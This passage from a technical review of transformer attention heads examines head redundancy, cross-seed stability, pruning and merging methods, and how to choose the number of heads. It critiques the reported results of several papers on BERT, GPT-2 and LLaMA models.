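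The design is worth copying, but some of the results look wrong. The table shows the four pairs from the same layer, with the separate losses calculated from the sums Rai and Ganguly report. They number layers and heads from zero.

| Pair (layer-head) | Output cosine | Loss from each alone | Loss from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 and 0-2 | 0.92 | 1.51 and 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1-0 and 1-3 | 0.95 | 0.74 and 1.50 | 0.74 |
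| 1-1 and 1-3 | 0.90 | 0.64 and 1.50 | 0.64 |
| 1-0 and 1-1 | 0.81 | 0.74 and 0.64 | 0.64 |

In every row, the loss from removing both heads equals the smaller of the two separate losses, to within rounding. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, but it would happen if the code had switched off only one head of each pair. Rai and Ganguly interpret these negative values of $S$ as redundancy, but heads that compensate for each other's removal should produce positive values. The four results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

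Pairs from different layers do not show this pattern. For example, removing heads 0-2 and 1-1 together had an effect of 1.33, close to the 1.37 sum of their separate effects. Their outputs had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, so the result fits the idea that dissimilar heads do separate work. It remains unclear whether similar heads compensate for each other's removal, because the affected pairs are the ones that would have tested this.

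A similar experiment on BERT-base would be manageable. The model has only 792 same-layer pairs of heads, and similarity scores could narrow these down. The experiment should include dissimilar pairs from the same layers for comparison.

### Whether another training run produces the same heads

All these measures describe heads in one trained model. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asked whether training the same design twice on the same data would produce the same heads. They trained small decoders in 26 configurations, changing only the random seed between runs of each.

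Of these configurations, 24 had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer. Some had feedforward networks and others did not, and each used one of two training algorithms. Bali and colleagues trained each of these 24 configurations 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The other two configurations were versions of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, and the team trained each of them 5 times on 9 billion tokens. In total, they trained 1,210 models.

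Heads have no fixed order, so head 3 in one run need not correspond to head 3 in another. Bali and colleagues therefore looked for the best match. For a head $h$ in one run, they computed the cosine between its flattened map and that of every head in the same layer of another run, averaged over 100 prompts, and took the highest value. They then averaged these values over all the other runs:

$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_{h'}\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_h(p),A^{n}_{h'}(p)\big)$$

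$N$ is the number of runs, $n$ indexes the other runs, $P$ is the set of prompts, and $A^n_{h'}(p)$ is the map of head $h'$ in run $n$. A stability of 1 means that every other run has a head with the same map.

In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. The 8- and 12-layer models generally had their least stable layer near the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing a head to match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most of the best matches came from the same layer, although the matches for middle-layer heads were spread across more layers.

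Middle-layer heads were also the most distinct, with maps least like those of other heads in the same layer. This is partly the same finding in another form, because when all the heads in a layer have nearly the same map and the layer looks similar in every run, any of them will match well, while a distinct head needs another run to have produced one like it. The method also lets several heads match the same one, so a high score does not guarantee that each head has its own counterpart.

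Sinks could affect the stability scores too, because Bali and colleagues compared whole maps. Heads that attend mostly to the first token would match well whatever else they do. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but some of the fall would happen anyway, because the first row of a decoder's map counts for less in a longer text.

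Bali and colleagues compared Adam, a standard training algorithm, with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. AdamW made heads considerably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feedforward networks, while performance stayed nearly the same. They had suspected that large weights cause instability, because layers with larger query weights were usually less stable. This correlation was strong in some models and almost absent in others. It is uninformative for the two-layer models, since any two points lie on a line.

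Another possible reason is that smaller query and key weights produce flatter attention, and flat maps all look alike. Measuring how evenly the heads spread their attention under each algorithm would test this.

Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads, but they measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with the cosine between maps. CKA, unlike the cosine, ignores rotations, so a higher score for the residual stream does not necessarily mean that it varies less.

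Researchers switched off each head and measured how much worse the model predicted text, to find out whether unstable heads matter. The correlation between a head's stability and the effect of removing it was weak and noisy within layers, but it tended to become more negative with depth. In later layers, less stable heads were somewhat more likely to be important. If this holds in larger models, some of the heads most worth explaining are also among the hardest to find again in another run.

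This affects how far anyone can generalise from a map. BERT's best heads for grammatical relations are in layers 4 to 9 of 12, around the depth where Bali and colleagues found heads least reproducible. Their models were small decoders, so BERT may behave differently. A grammatical pattern could also persist at a stability of 0.70, because the most-attended-word test uses only the largest weight in certain rows, and the rest of the map can vary. Still, finding a direct-object head in one trained BERT does not show that this kind of model reliably learns one. That would require running the same test on models trained from several seeds.

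A head count based on similarity needs the same check. Suppose someone groups a layer's 12 heads by how similar their maps are, gets 7 groups, and concludes that 7 heads would be enough. Another run might produce 5 groups or 9, especially in the middle layers, and the spread would show how far to trust the estimate of 7. The effect of AdamW is another reason for caution, because it suggests that the heads a model learns can depend on a training choice that hardly affects performance.

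## Removing and merging heads that look redundant

Researchers can choose which heads to remove using importance scores, which estimate how much worse a model gets without a head, or similarity scores, which measure how closely heads duplicate each other.

Suppose a layer has four heads. A and B do the same work, so the layer needs only one of them. C does something no other head does, and D does nothing useful but has an unusual attention map.

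| Head | Accuracy lost if removed alone | Similar head |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B |
| B | 0 | A |
| C | 5 | none |
| D | 0 | none |

Removing two heads by importance alone may remove both A and B, losing the function they share. Keeping one head from each group of similar heads removes only A or B and keeps the useless D. The best choice is to remove D and either A or B, which requires information about both importance and similarity.

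Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, give a formula that separates importance from overlap. If $o_a$ is the output of head $a$ after its output matrix, removing a set $S$ of heads changes the layer's output by the sum of their outputs. The expected squared size of this change is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{a\in S}o_a\Big\|^2=\sum_{a\in S}\mathbb{E}\|o_a\|^2+\sum_{a\ne b\in S}\mathbb{E}[o_a\cdot o_b]$$

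The first sum on the right measures each head separately, and the second measures how much the heads overlap. If two heads both output (1, 0), removing one causes an error of 1 and removing both causes an error of 4. If they output (1, 0) and (−1, 0), removing both causes no error, because the outputs cancel.

Removing even an exact duplicate therefore changes the layer's output. If two heads each output (1, 0), removing one reduces the layer's output from (2, 0) to (1, 0). Doubling the remaining head's output matrix would restore the original output exactly. If the heads are only approximate duplicates, further training has to make up the difference.

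### Importance scores and learned gates

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from two trained models without retraining them. One was an English-to-French translation model with 6 encoder layers of 16 heads each, and the other was BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI. Removing the translation model's 96 encoder heads one at a time changed the BLEU score significantly in only 8 cases, and in half of those the score went up.

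They then kept only the best head in a layer, one layer at a time. In BERT, this caused no significant loss in any layer, and the largest drop was 0.96 percentage points. In the translation model, doing this to the last layer of attention from the decoder to the encoder lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points, from 36.05. Each test left every other layer intact, so the results do not show that a model could run on one head per layer.

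To prune the whole model, Michel and colleagues needed a quick way to rank heads. They multiplied each head's output by a mask $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the normal model, and measured how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to it:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|=\mathbb{E}_x\left|o_h(x)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial o_h(x)}\right|$$

Scoring all the heads takes one forward and one backward pass per text. Without the absolute value, the score of a head that helps on some texts and hurts on others could average out to zero. The score measures the effect of a small change to the mask, so it can be a poor estimate of the effect of removing the head completely.

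When the lowest-scoring heads were removed first, the translation model could lose about 20 percent of its heads and BERT about 40 percent before performance noticeably fell. Removing more caused a sharp drop. On an easier task, judging whether film reviews are positive, BERT could lose up to 60 percent.

Voita and colleagues made the choice of heads part of training. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$, a random number between 0 and 1 that has some probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1. The training loss is

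$$L=L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_h\big(1-P(g_h=0)\big)$$

The sum is the expected number of heads still in use, so a larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. They started from a trained model and kept the decoder fixed so that it could not take over the work of the encoder's heads. By the end, each gate was almost certain to be fully open or fully closed.

Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from the English-Russian news model lowered its score by 0.15 BLEU. The film subtitle model needed only 4 encoder heads to stay within 0.25 BLEU of its full score. When all three kinds of attention had gates, pruning removed the encoder's self-attention heads first and kept most of the heads that connect the decoder to the encoder.

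Most of the surviving encoder heads had functions that Voita and colleagues had already identified. Some attended to a neighbouring word at least 90 percent of the time, some followed a dependency relation, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. The subtitle model still had heads with all these functions when only 17 heads were left. This is good evidence that attention between grammatically linked words helps translation. However, the heads changed during pruning, and some positional heads began to track dependency relations as well. The survivors therefore show what a small encoder needs, which may differ from what the same heads did in the full model. A model trained from scratch with the same few heads did somewhat worse than the pruned one.

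With these gates, the user controls the number of heads only indirectly, through $\lambda$. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, found that raising $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of heads left in BERT from 30 to 11. In their own method, DSP, the user chooses the number of heads to keep, $K$. DSP learns a score for each head, adds random noise to the scores, and opens the gates of the $K$ heads with the highest results. The gates start training partly open, which lets gradients reach the scores, and gradually settle on one set of heads.

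Joint DSP trains the model's weights and the head scores together, while Pipelined DSP learns only the scores, after the model has been trained. On MNLI, with 24 of BERT-base's 144 heads left, accuracy stayed above 70 percent with Pipelined DSP but fell below 50 percent with Michel and colleagues' ranking. Joint DSP could leave just 12 heads and reduce accuracy by only 5.5 points. The number of heads that BERT can do without therefore depends heavily on whether the rest of the model can adapt.

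### Keeping one head from each group

None of these methods compares heads with one another. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (Livertovsky, Somin and Singer, 2026) introduces CAHP, which groups similar heads across the whole model and keeps the most important head in each group.

CAHP first gives each head a signature. It crops the padding from the head's maps and resizes every map to the same grid, 32 by 32 for short texts. For each cell of the grid, it then computes the mean and variance of the attention weight in each class of text, such as positive and negative reviews. The signature records how well each cell separates each pair of classes, measured by the Jeffries-Matusita distance:

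$$\mathrm{JM}=2(1-e^{-B}),\qquad B=\frac18\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}+\frac12\ln\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the cell's means in the two classes, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are its variances. The usual formula for $B$ has 1/4 where the paper has 1/8. If a cell has a mean of 0.1 in one class and 0.3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both, $B$ is 0.25 and the distance is 0.44 out of a maximum of 2. With five classes there are ten pairs, so each head's signature has 10,240 numbers.

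Two heads can have similar signatures even when their maps look very different. For example, one head may always attend to the previous word and another to the next word. If neither map changes with the class, both signatures are close to zero, and CAHP treats the heads as near duplicates. Like the maps, the signatures leave out the values.

The method then uses t-SNE to place the heads in a space of a few dimensions, and groups them by k-medoids clustering, which picks $k$ typical heads and assigns every other head to the nearest one. It repeats this for every possible $k$ and scores each result by the average over all heads of

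$$1-\frac{a}{b}$$

where $a$ is a head's distance to the typical head of its own group and $b$ is its average distance to those of the other groups. If every head forms its own group, $a$ is zero and the score is 1. CAHP fits a polynomial to the curve of scores and picks the knee, the point where adding more groups starts to help much less. From each group it keeps the head with the highest gradient-based importance, and it keeps at least one head per layer. Finally, it trains the pruned model for three more epochs (passes through the training data).

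Livertovsky and colleagues tested CAHP on MNLI and on SST-5, the task of sorting film reviews into five levels of sentiment. They made every other method keep the same number of heads as CAHP. The table compares CAHP's accuracy with that of Joint DSP, the strongest of the other methods, at the mildest and most severe pruning.

| Model and task | Heads kept | CAHP | Joint DSP | Unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
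| BERT-large, SST-5 | 47.0% | 55.5 | 54.6 | 56.8 |
| BERT-large, SST-5 | 15.3% | 53.3 | 52.2 | 56.8 |
| BERT-base, SST-5 | 47.9% | 52.7 | 51.0 | 53.6 |
| BERT-base, SST-5 | 18.1% | 51.0 | 48.4 | 53.6 |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 45.7% | 85.9 | 85.9 | 86.5 |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 14.8% | 84.0 | 84.5 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 47.2% | 83.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 19.4% | 81.8 | 81.2 | 84.2 |

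CAHP slightly outperforms Joint DSP on SST-5 and roughly matches it on MNLI. Part of the lead may come from training rather than from the choice of heads, because CAHP starts from a model already trained on the task and trains it again after pruning, while Joint DSP starts from the general pretrained model.

Two other methods did far worse. With 15 percent of BERT-large's heads left, Pipelined DSP scored 31.1 on SST-5 and AttAttr, which ranks heads by their contribution to the output, scored 31.0. Livertovsky and colleagues followed the original procedures for both methods, so neither model was trained after pruning. That choice is defensible, but it makes the 22-point gap weak evidence of which method picks better heads. A fairer test would also prune models by importance alone and at random, then train them for the same three epochs.

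CAHP's choice of the number of heads is also less automatic than claimed, because the position of the knee depends on the degree of the polynomial, which the user must set. On SST-5, degree 2 keeps 47 percent of BERT-large's 384 heads, or about 180, and degree 6 keeps 15 percent, or about 59. The degree is also harder to interpret than a head count. The curve shows how well the groups fit the heads and doesn't measure accuracy, so the knee may not be where accuracy starts to fall.

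Under severe pruning on SST-5, Joint DSP kept mostly heads in layers 10 to 12 of BERT-base, and Livertovsky and colleagues argue from this that gradient-based methods favour layers close to the output. Li and colleagues had found the opposite on MNLI, where Joint DSP removed heads from those layers first. The bias may come from the task or the training set-up rather than from gradients.

The two methods also chose quite different heads. In one run on BERT-base, each kept 69 of the 144 heads, and 36 of those were the same. Two random choices of 69 would share 33 on average. Under severe pruning, each kept 26 heads and they shared 11, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Both sets worked fairly well after training, so BERT seems to have many adequate subsets of heads. If one method keeps a head, that is therefore weak evidence that the model needs it.

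### Large generative models

Pruning current models without retraining does much more damage. In *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) removed heads from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method uses only the weights, keeping heads whose weight matrices have unusually large rows and removing ordinary ones. They compared it with several rankings that need data, including one based on gradients. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for different shares of heads removed.

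| Model | Ranking | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Gradients | 11.1 | 17.7 | 47.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Weight size | 20.4 | 41.4 | 7,227 |
| Mistral-7B | Gradients | 93.6 | 13.3 | 54.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Weight size | 22.5 | 121.0 | 1,072 |
| OPT-6.7B | Weight size | 18.5 | 27.9 | 152.0 |

Even with the better ranking, LLaMA-3-8B's perplexity more than quadruples between 12.5 and 50 percent. The weight-based ranking is also sensitive to its threshold for "unusually large". Moving the threshold from 2 to 2.5 standard deviations cut LLaMA-3-8B's perplexity at 50 percent from 7,227 to 283, but raised Mistral-7B's from 1,072 to 2,479.

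The gradient result for Mistral-7B is odd because removing twice as many heads lowered perplexity from 93.6 to 13.3. If the larger set contains the smaller one, removing the extra heads must have repaired the damage. This could happen if the heads' outputs cancel, but an error is at least as likely. Dewage and colleagues used one random seed and did not include a random ranking in their comparison.

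Xu and colleagues' formula can test whether accounting for overlap helps in such models. Their method removes one unit at a time, always choosing the one whose removal adds least to the total error, given the units already removed. They pruned heads and parts of the feedforward networks of LLaMA2-7B together, then repeated this with the overlap terms set to zero. At 50 percent pruning, the overlap terms lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 22.9 to 18.2 and raised average accuracy on seven reasoning tests from 40.9 to 44.9 percent. At 30 percent pruning, they raised accuracy from 52.1 to 54.9 percent but made perplexity on newspaper text slightly worse. The unpruned model's average accuracy was 61.4 percent.

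Deciding how much to remove from each layer mattered more. When Xu and colleagues pruned every layer equally, accuracy fell to 34.0 at 50 percent pruning. They pruned heads and feedforward networks together, so the results do not show how much the overlap between heads contributed.

They also report that overlap terms make up more than 60 percent of the error matrix in most layers, and conclude that treating units separately is invalid. But a layer with 32 heads has 992 off-diagonal entries and 32 diagonal ones. The overlap terms would reach 60 percent of the total if they averaged about 5 percent of a head's own term, so the figure could occur even if any two heads were nearly unrelated.

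*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another method, which treats heads as redundant and prunes them if they put most of their attention on the first token, an attention sink. This should find heads that are idle on the texts tested. But BERT's direct-object head also attends to a separator whenever it has no object to link, so a head that matters in a minority of cases can still put most of its attention on a sink on average.

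Removing heads does not always make a model faster. Dewage and colleagues set the removed heads' weights to zero, but the software still computed them. With half the heads zeroed, the effect ranged from a small slowdown to a speedup of about 3.5 percent. Deleting the heads works better. Michel and colleagues deleted half of BERT's heads and processed 17.5 percent more texts per second in batches of 16 or 64, but only 1.9 percent more with one text at a time. Li and colleagues deleted more than 90 percent of BERT's heads, which made the model about 33 percent faster and 24 percent smaller.

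For models with grouped-query attention, *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes a set of keys and values together with all the query heads that use it, and chooses the sets by their effect on perplexity. This saves more memory than deleting single query heads, but a group may contain both useful and useless heads.

### Redundant for which task

A head that looks redundant on one test may be doing something the test does not measure. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) examined this with passages that models can recite from their training data. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They also used lengths of 16 and 50 tokens.

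To find redundant heads, they froze the model and learned a gate for each head. The training loss rewarded closed gates and penalised them only if the model predicted Wikipedia text worse than before. In GPT-2-XL, this removed 729 of 1,200 heads. For comparison, they also removed 729 heads at random and averaged the results over five random choices.

| Heads removed from GPT-2-XL | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Passages recited |
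|---|---|---|
| None | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| 729 chosen with the gates | 9.16 | 473 |
| 729 chosen at random | 146.82 | 330 |

The random baseline shows that GPT-2-XL cannot work without just any 61 percent of its heads, and that a model can stop reciting passages because it no longer works. With the chosen heads removed, GPT-2-XL predicts Wikipedia text slightly better than before but recites 91.5 percent fewer passages. Two larger models, Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, showed the same pattern after losing 396 and 374 heads.

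Exact recitation is a demanding test, though. If the pruned model had an independent 7.4 percent chance of changing each token, it would recite only 8.5 percent of 32-token passages exactly, which matches the result. A modest change to the predictions could therefore produce most of the fall. Still, pruning affected memorised text more than other text. The average gap between the model's two highest token scores halved on memorised passages, from 7.68 to 3.86, but fell only from 2.02 to 1.76 on others.

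Before pruning, more heads also put nearly all their attention on the same token in memorised passages than in other passages. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that many heads together make the model confident enough to recite, and that pruning weakens this joint signal, but they say the evidence is only correlational. If they are right, heads that look like duplicates in a similarity measure could still matter, because their outputs add up.

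The benchmark also affected which heads counted as redundant. When the gates had to preserve performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they removed a different set of 558 heads from GPT-2-XL. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 61.5 percent compared with 61.3, and the number of recited passages fell to 1,133. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report each pruned model's performance only on the benchmark used to choose its heads, so the better Wikipedia perplexity may mean the gates tuned GPT-2-XL to Wikipedia at the expense of other text.

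The recitation counts reported for GPT-2-XL after random head removal are identical for the two benchmarks at all three passage lengths, although one model had 471 heads left and the other 642. At least one set of counts is probably a copying error, so this comparison needs checking.

### Merging heads

Merging replaces several similar heads, or parts of them, with a shared version. The most common use is converting a trained model to grouped-query attention, which merges only the keys and values. The simplest conversion averages each group's key matrices and, separately, its value matrices, then trains the model further.

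Averaging works badly if the heads use different coordinates. In the earlier example of two heads with the same map, head B's values were head A's rotated by 90 degrees. For *dogs*, A had (1, 0) and B had (0, 1), and their average, (0.5, 0.5), suits neither head. But if we rotate B's values back and put the opposite rotation into B's output matrix, B's output stays the same, and the two heads can share one set of values without loss.

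Jin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*, do this for real heads, which are never exact rotations of each other. They run the model on 128 passages and collect the values $X$ and $Y$ that two heads produce. Procrustes analysis then finds the rotation $Q$ (reflections also count) that brings them closest:

$$\min_Q\|QX-Y\|^2$$

A standard decomposition of the matrix $YX^\top$ gives the answer. For groups of more than two heads, they repeatedly align each head with the group's average. Keys are harder to align because LLaMA models encode position by rotating pairs of entries. Only rotations within the same pairs leave the model unchanged, so keys cannot be aligned as closely as values.

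In LLaMA2-7B, most heads' keys and values were almost at right angles to those of other heads before alignment and much more similar to them afterwards. A similarity measure that ignores rotations, such as CKA, is therefore the right kind for deciding which heads to merge.

To form groups, Jin and colleagues start from a random grouping, swap two heads from different groups, and keep the swap if it raises the total similarity after alignment. They call this simulated annealing, although that method usually also accepts some swaps that lower the similarity. They then give each group a shared key matrix and a shared value matrix, and gradually move the heads over to them during training. A fine-tuned copy of the original model serves as the teacher.

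As a control, they merged neighbouring heads, which is an arbitrary grouping because the order of heads in a layer has no meaning. The table shows average accuracy on eight question-answering tests, with alignment by Euclidean distance and similar heads grouped by their values.

| Model and sets of keys and values left | Neighbours, no alignment | Neighbours, aligned | Similar heads, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
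| LLaMA2-7B, 16 of 32 | 84.60 | 86.16 | 86.35 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 8 of 32 | 81.65 | 84.54 | 84.42 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 4 of 32 | 77.03 | 81.77 | 82.36 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, 8 of 16 | 64.99 | 68.54 | 68.53 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, 4 of 16 | 59.55 | 65.33 | 65.66 |

Alignment adds between 1.6 and 5.8 points. Choosing similar heads to merge adds at most 0.6 more, and in two cases slightly lowers the score. Grouping heads by the similarity of their keys instead of their values often does worse than merging neighbouring heads. Perhaps alignment makes most heads similar enough that it hardly matters which ones are merged, or perhaps further training evens out the differences. Either way, these results give little support to the idea that one must find the right duplicates before merging.

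The versions with 16 sets appear to beat the LLaMA2-7B teacher, which scored 85.48, but this may be because they trained on the tasks for five epochs and the teacher trained for two.

### Sharing an estimate between heads

Heads can also share part of their computation while remaining separate. *ProxyAttn* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this to process long texts faster. Much of the attention in a long text goes to a small part of it, so a model can save time by skipping blocks of tokens that would receive little weight. Those blocks are hard to find without computing all the attention first.

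ProxyAttn averages the queries and keys of a group of heads to make one proxy head. It computes the proxy's attention on a sample of the tokens and takes the largest weight in each block as the block's importance. All the heads in the group use this ranking, but each has its own budget of blocks, because a head with diffuse attention may need many more than one with concentrated attention. The budget is the number of blocks needed to cover, for example, 95 percent of the head's attention from the end of the text. Each head then uses its own queries to compute attention weights on its chosen blocks.

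The idea came from observing Llama-3.1-8B on texts of 8,000 tokens. Except in the first layer, the 1,024 tokens that received the most attention from one head usually also received much of the attention from the other heads in its layer. A shared attention sink could produce this result, so the researchers removed the sink tokens and rescaled the remaining attention, but the heads still overlapped substantially.

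On RULER, a set of long-text tasks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 89.5 with full attention and 90.2 with ProxyAttn, which skipped 69 percent of the computation. One proxy was enough for all 32 heads in a layer of this model. Qwen2.5-7B needed about four proxies, and its average fell from 87.9 to 87.3. On Llama-3.1-70B, using a single proxy for 64 heads lowered the score from 65.0 to 62.2 and halved the time before the first word of the answer.

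These speed gains are much larger than those from deleting heads. Attention ran up to 10.3 times as fast with 256,000 tokens, and the whole reading phase ran up to 2.4 times as fast with 128,000. However, the method helps only with inputs of around 32,000 tokens or more. The researchers used full attention while the model generated its answer.

Wang and colleagues did not compare their groups with arbitrary ones. Llama uses one proxy per layer, so there is no grouping to compare. In Qwen, heads that already share keys are grouped together, and testing random groups of the same size would show whether that matters. ProxyAttn also relies on quite a loose similarity between heads. Two heads can need the same blocks of a long text while attending to different words within them and copying different information, so using one proxy for 32 heads does not mean that the model could work without the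 other 31.

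## Choosing the number of heads and deciding when to add more

Pruning and merging start from a model that already has heads, so whoever trains the model has to choose how many first. If the heads divide a fixed width, adding heads lets a layer compute more attention patterns at once, but each pattern has to be simpler.

### What a small head cannot do

The extreme case is a head of size 1, where every query and key is a single number and each score is the product of a query and a key. A token with a positive query gives its largest weight to the token with the largest key, and a token with a negative query gives it to the token with the smallest key. In a text of three tokens, the token with the middle key never receives the largest weight, so no choice of matrices can make every token attend mostly to itself.

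Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved a general version in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*. If a head's size is at least the number of tokens in a text, and the token vectors are linearly independent, the head can produce any table of positive attention weights with the right query and key matrices. The proof uses the logarithms of the desired weights as scores, which the softmax turns back into the weights. A smaller head cannot produce some tables, a limit they call the low-rank bottleneck.

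But a model doesn't need to produce every possible table. For example, a head of size 2 can make any number of tokens attend mostly to themselves. Each token gets a different point on a circle, which serves as both its query and its key. Every point has its largest dot product with itself, and increasing the circle's radius makes the pattern as sharp as needed. The theorem gives a head size that is always enough, but it can be far larger than a useful pattern requires.

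Bhojanapalli and colleagues also compared versions of BERT-large with different numbers of heads, all with 336 million parameters:

| Heads per layer | Head size | Question answering (SQuAD, F1) | Sentence implication (MNLI, accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 90.89 | 85.0 |
| 16 | 64 | 90.61 | 84.5 |
| 32 | 32 | 90.45 | 84.4 |

Most of the training texts had 128 tokens, so only the 8-head version meets the theorem's condition. The scores are in the expected order, but cutting head size to a quarter lowers the question-answering score by less than half a point, so the bottleneck seems mild here. The table doesn't show whether 4 heads would have scored even higher.

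They recommended setting the head size to the length of the text, regardless of the number of heads. This is no longer practical. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, released in 2026, accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens and has a width of 7,168, so even a single head as wide as the model would be far smaller than the recommended size.

The bottleneck can be severe when a task requires comparing many features at once. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) tests in-context regression, in which the prompt gives example inputs with their outputs and the model predicts the output for a new input. A natural approach is to give more weight to examples that resemble the new input, but a head of size 16 can compare inputs along only 16 directions. Transformers of various sizes failed unless the head size was nearly as large as the number of entries in each input.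 The number of features a head has to compare therefore seems a better guide to its size than the length of the text.

### How developers choose

Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters that Moonshot released in 2025, has 64 heads per layer. DeepSeek-V3 has a similar design and the same number of layers, 61, but it has 128 heads per layer. DeepSeek used about twice as many heads as layers to make better use of memory bandwidth. Moonshot wanted its model to work on long tasks, where each head adds a lot of computation. With 128,000 tokens of context, going from 64 heads to 128 would have increased the computation needed to run the model by 83 percent.

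To measure the benefit of the extra heads, Moonshot trained pairs of much smaller models on the same number of tokens. In each pair, one model had as many heads as layers, and the other had twice as many heads. Doubling the heads lowered the validation loss by 0.5 to 1.2 percent, which Moonshot judged too small a gain to justify the extra heads. If the head size stayed the same, the models with more heads also had more parameters, so part of the gain may have come from their size.

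Kimi K3 has 96 heads and 93 layers, so Moonshot again set the number of heads close to the number of layers. Moonshot doesn't explain this choice in the model card. K3 uses a newer mechanism, Kimi Delta Attention, in 69 of its layers, so the compute figures for K2 may not apply to it.

Moonshot weighed loss against cost, and a measured curve can help with that. According to *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025), the loss follows a power law plus a constant as the number $h$ of query heads grows:

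$$L(h)=a\,h^{-b}+c$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive numbers fitted to the results. Each doubling of the number of heads divides the first term by $2^b$. If $b$ were 1, going from 8 heads to 16 would halve that term, and going from 16 to 32 would halve it again, so the second doubling would gain half as much as the first. The curve never becomes flat. If it holds, each added head still helps, and the right number depends on the resources another head requires.

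### Estimating the number from the data

Boya, Bandaru and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension*, tried to find the number of heads before training. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of vectors varies. They reasoned that if token vectors vary in about ten directions and a layer has many more than ten heads, the extra heads have little left to attend to. They call this an analogy and note that nothing ties one head to one direction.

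To estimate the dimension, they took 60,000 token vectors that DistilBERT had produced for Wikipedia text. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each vector into a shorter code of 64 numbers and rebuilds the vector from it. During training they switched off a random number of the later entries in the code, which made the network store the most important information in the earlier ones. They then sorted the entries by how much they varied and counted those before the variation levels off.

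The result depends heavily on one setting, the weight that training gives to keeping the code simple:

| Setting | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated dimension | 34.0 | 17.0 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

Boya and colleagues chose a setting of 4 because it is the knee of the reconstruction error curve, the point where the curve bends most sharply. CAHP chooses its number of groups in a similar way. A setting of 4 gives an estimate of 9.2, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.6 to 9.8. The interval covers only the variation between random seeds at that setting, and the neighbouring settings give estimates outside it. The knee also depends on where the sweep ends. If the sweep had ended at 6 instead of 8, the same rule would have put the knee at 3 and given an estimate of 10.4.

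They then trained small four-layer transformers from scratch with either 10 or 32 heads per layer. Every head had size 16, so the 32-head model was larger. They trained each model with ten random seeds and had decided in advance to treat differences within one percentage point as negligible.

| Task | 10 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 82.13% | 81.95% |
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 70.47% | 70.37% |

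Both differences were well within the margin, and the smaller model had 69 percent fewer attention parameters and 13 percent fewer parameters in total. The paraphrase result is weak evidence, because always giving the more common answer would score 68.4 percent. The sentiment result is more convincing, but it shows only that 10 heads are enough for this model, since Boya and colleagues tried no other numbers. At a width of 128 and a head size of 16, the usual convention would give 8 heads. The method therefore recommended slightly more heads than the convention, while the larger model had 32, four times the conventional number.

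The way the number 10 was chosen also weakens the evidence. Boya and colleagues report that it came from an early version of the analysis, which used a faulty method for finding the bend. In later tests on artificial curves, that method returned only values at the two ends of the range, so it is unclear how it arrived at 10. They fixed the number before the classification experiments and obtained the corrected estimate of 9.2 afterwards.

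They also compared starting with 10 heads with pruning down to 10. They trained 32-head models on the film reviews, measured how much masking each head raised the loss, and kept the ten most important heads per layer. Accuracy fell to 71.69 percent after pruning and recovered to 81.50 after further training. The models that started with 10 heads scored 0.63 points higher. The difference was consistent across seeds (p = 0.008), but it amounts to five or six of the 872 test sentences and is within the margin that Boya and colleagues had called negligible. The practical advantage of starting with 10 heads is not having to train the larger model first.

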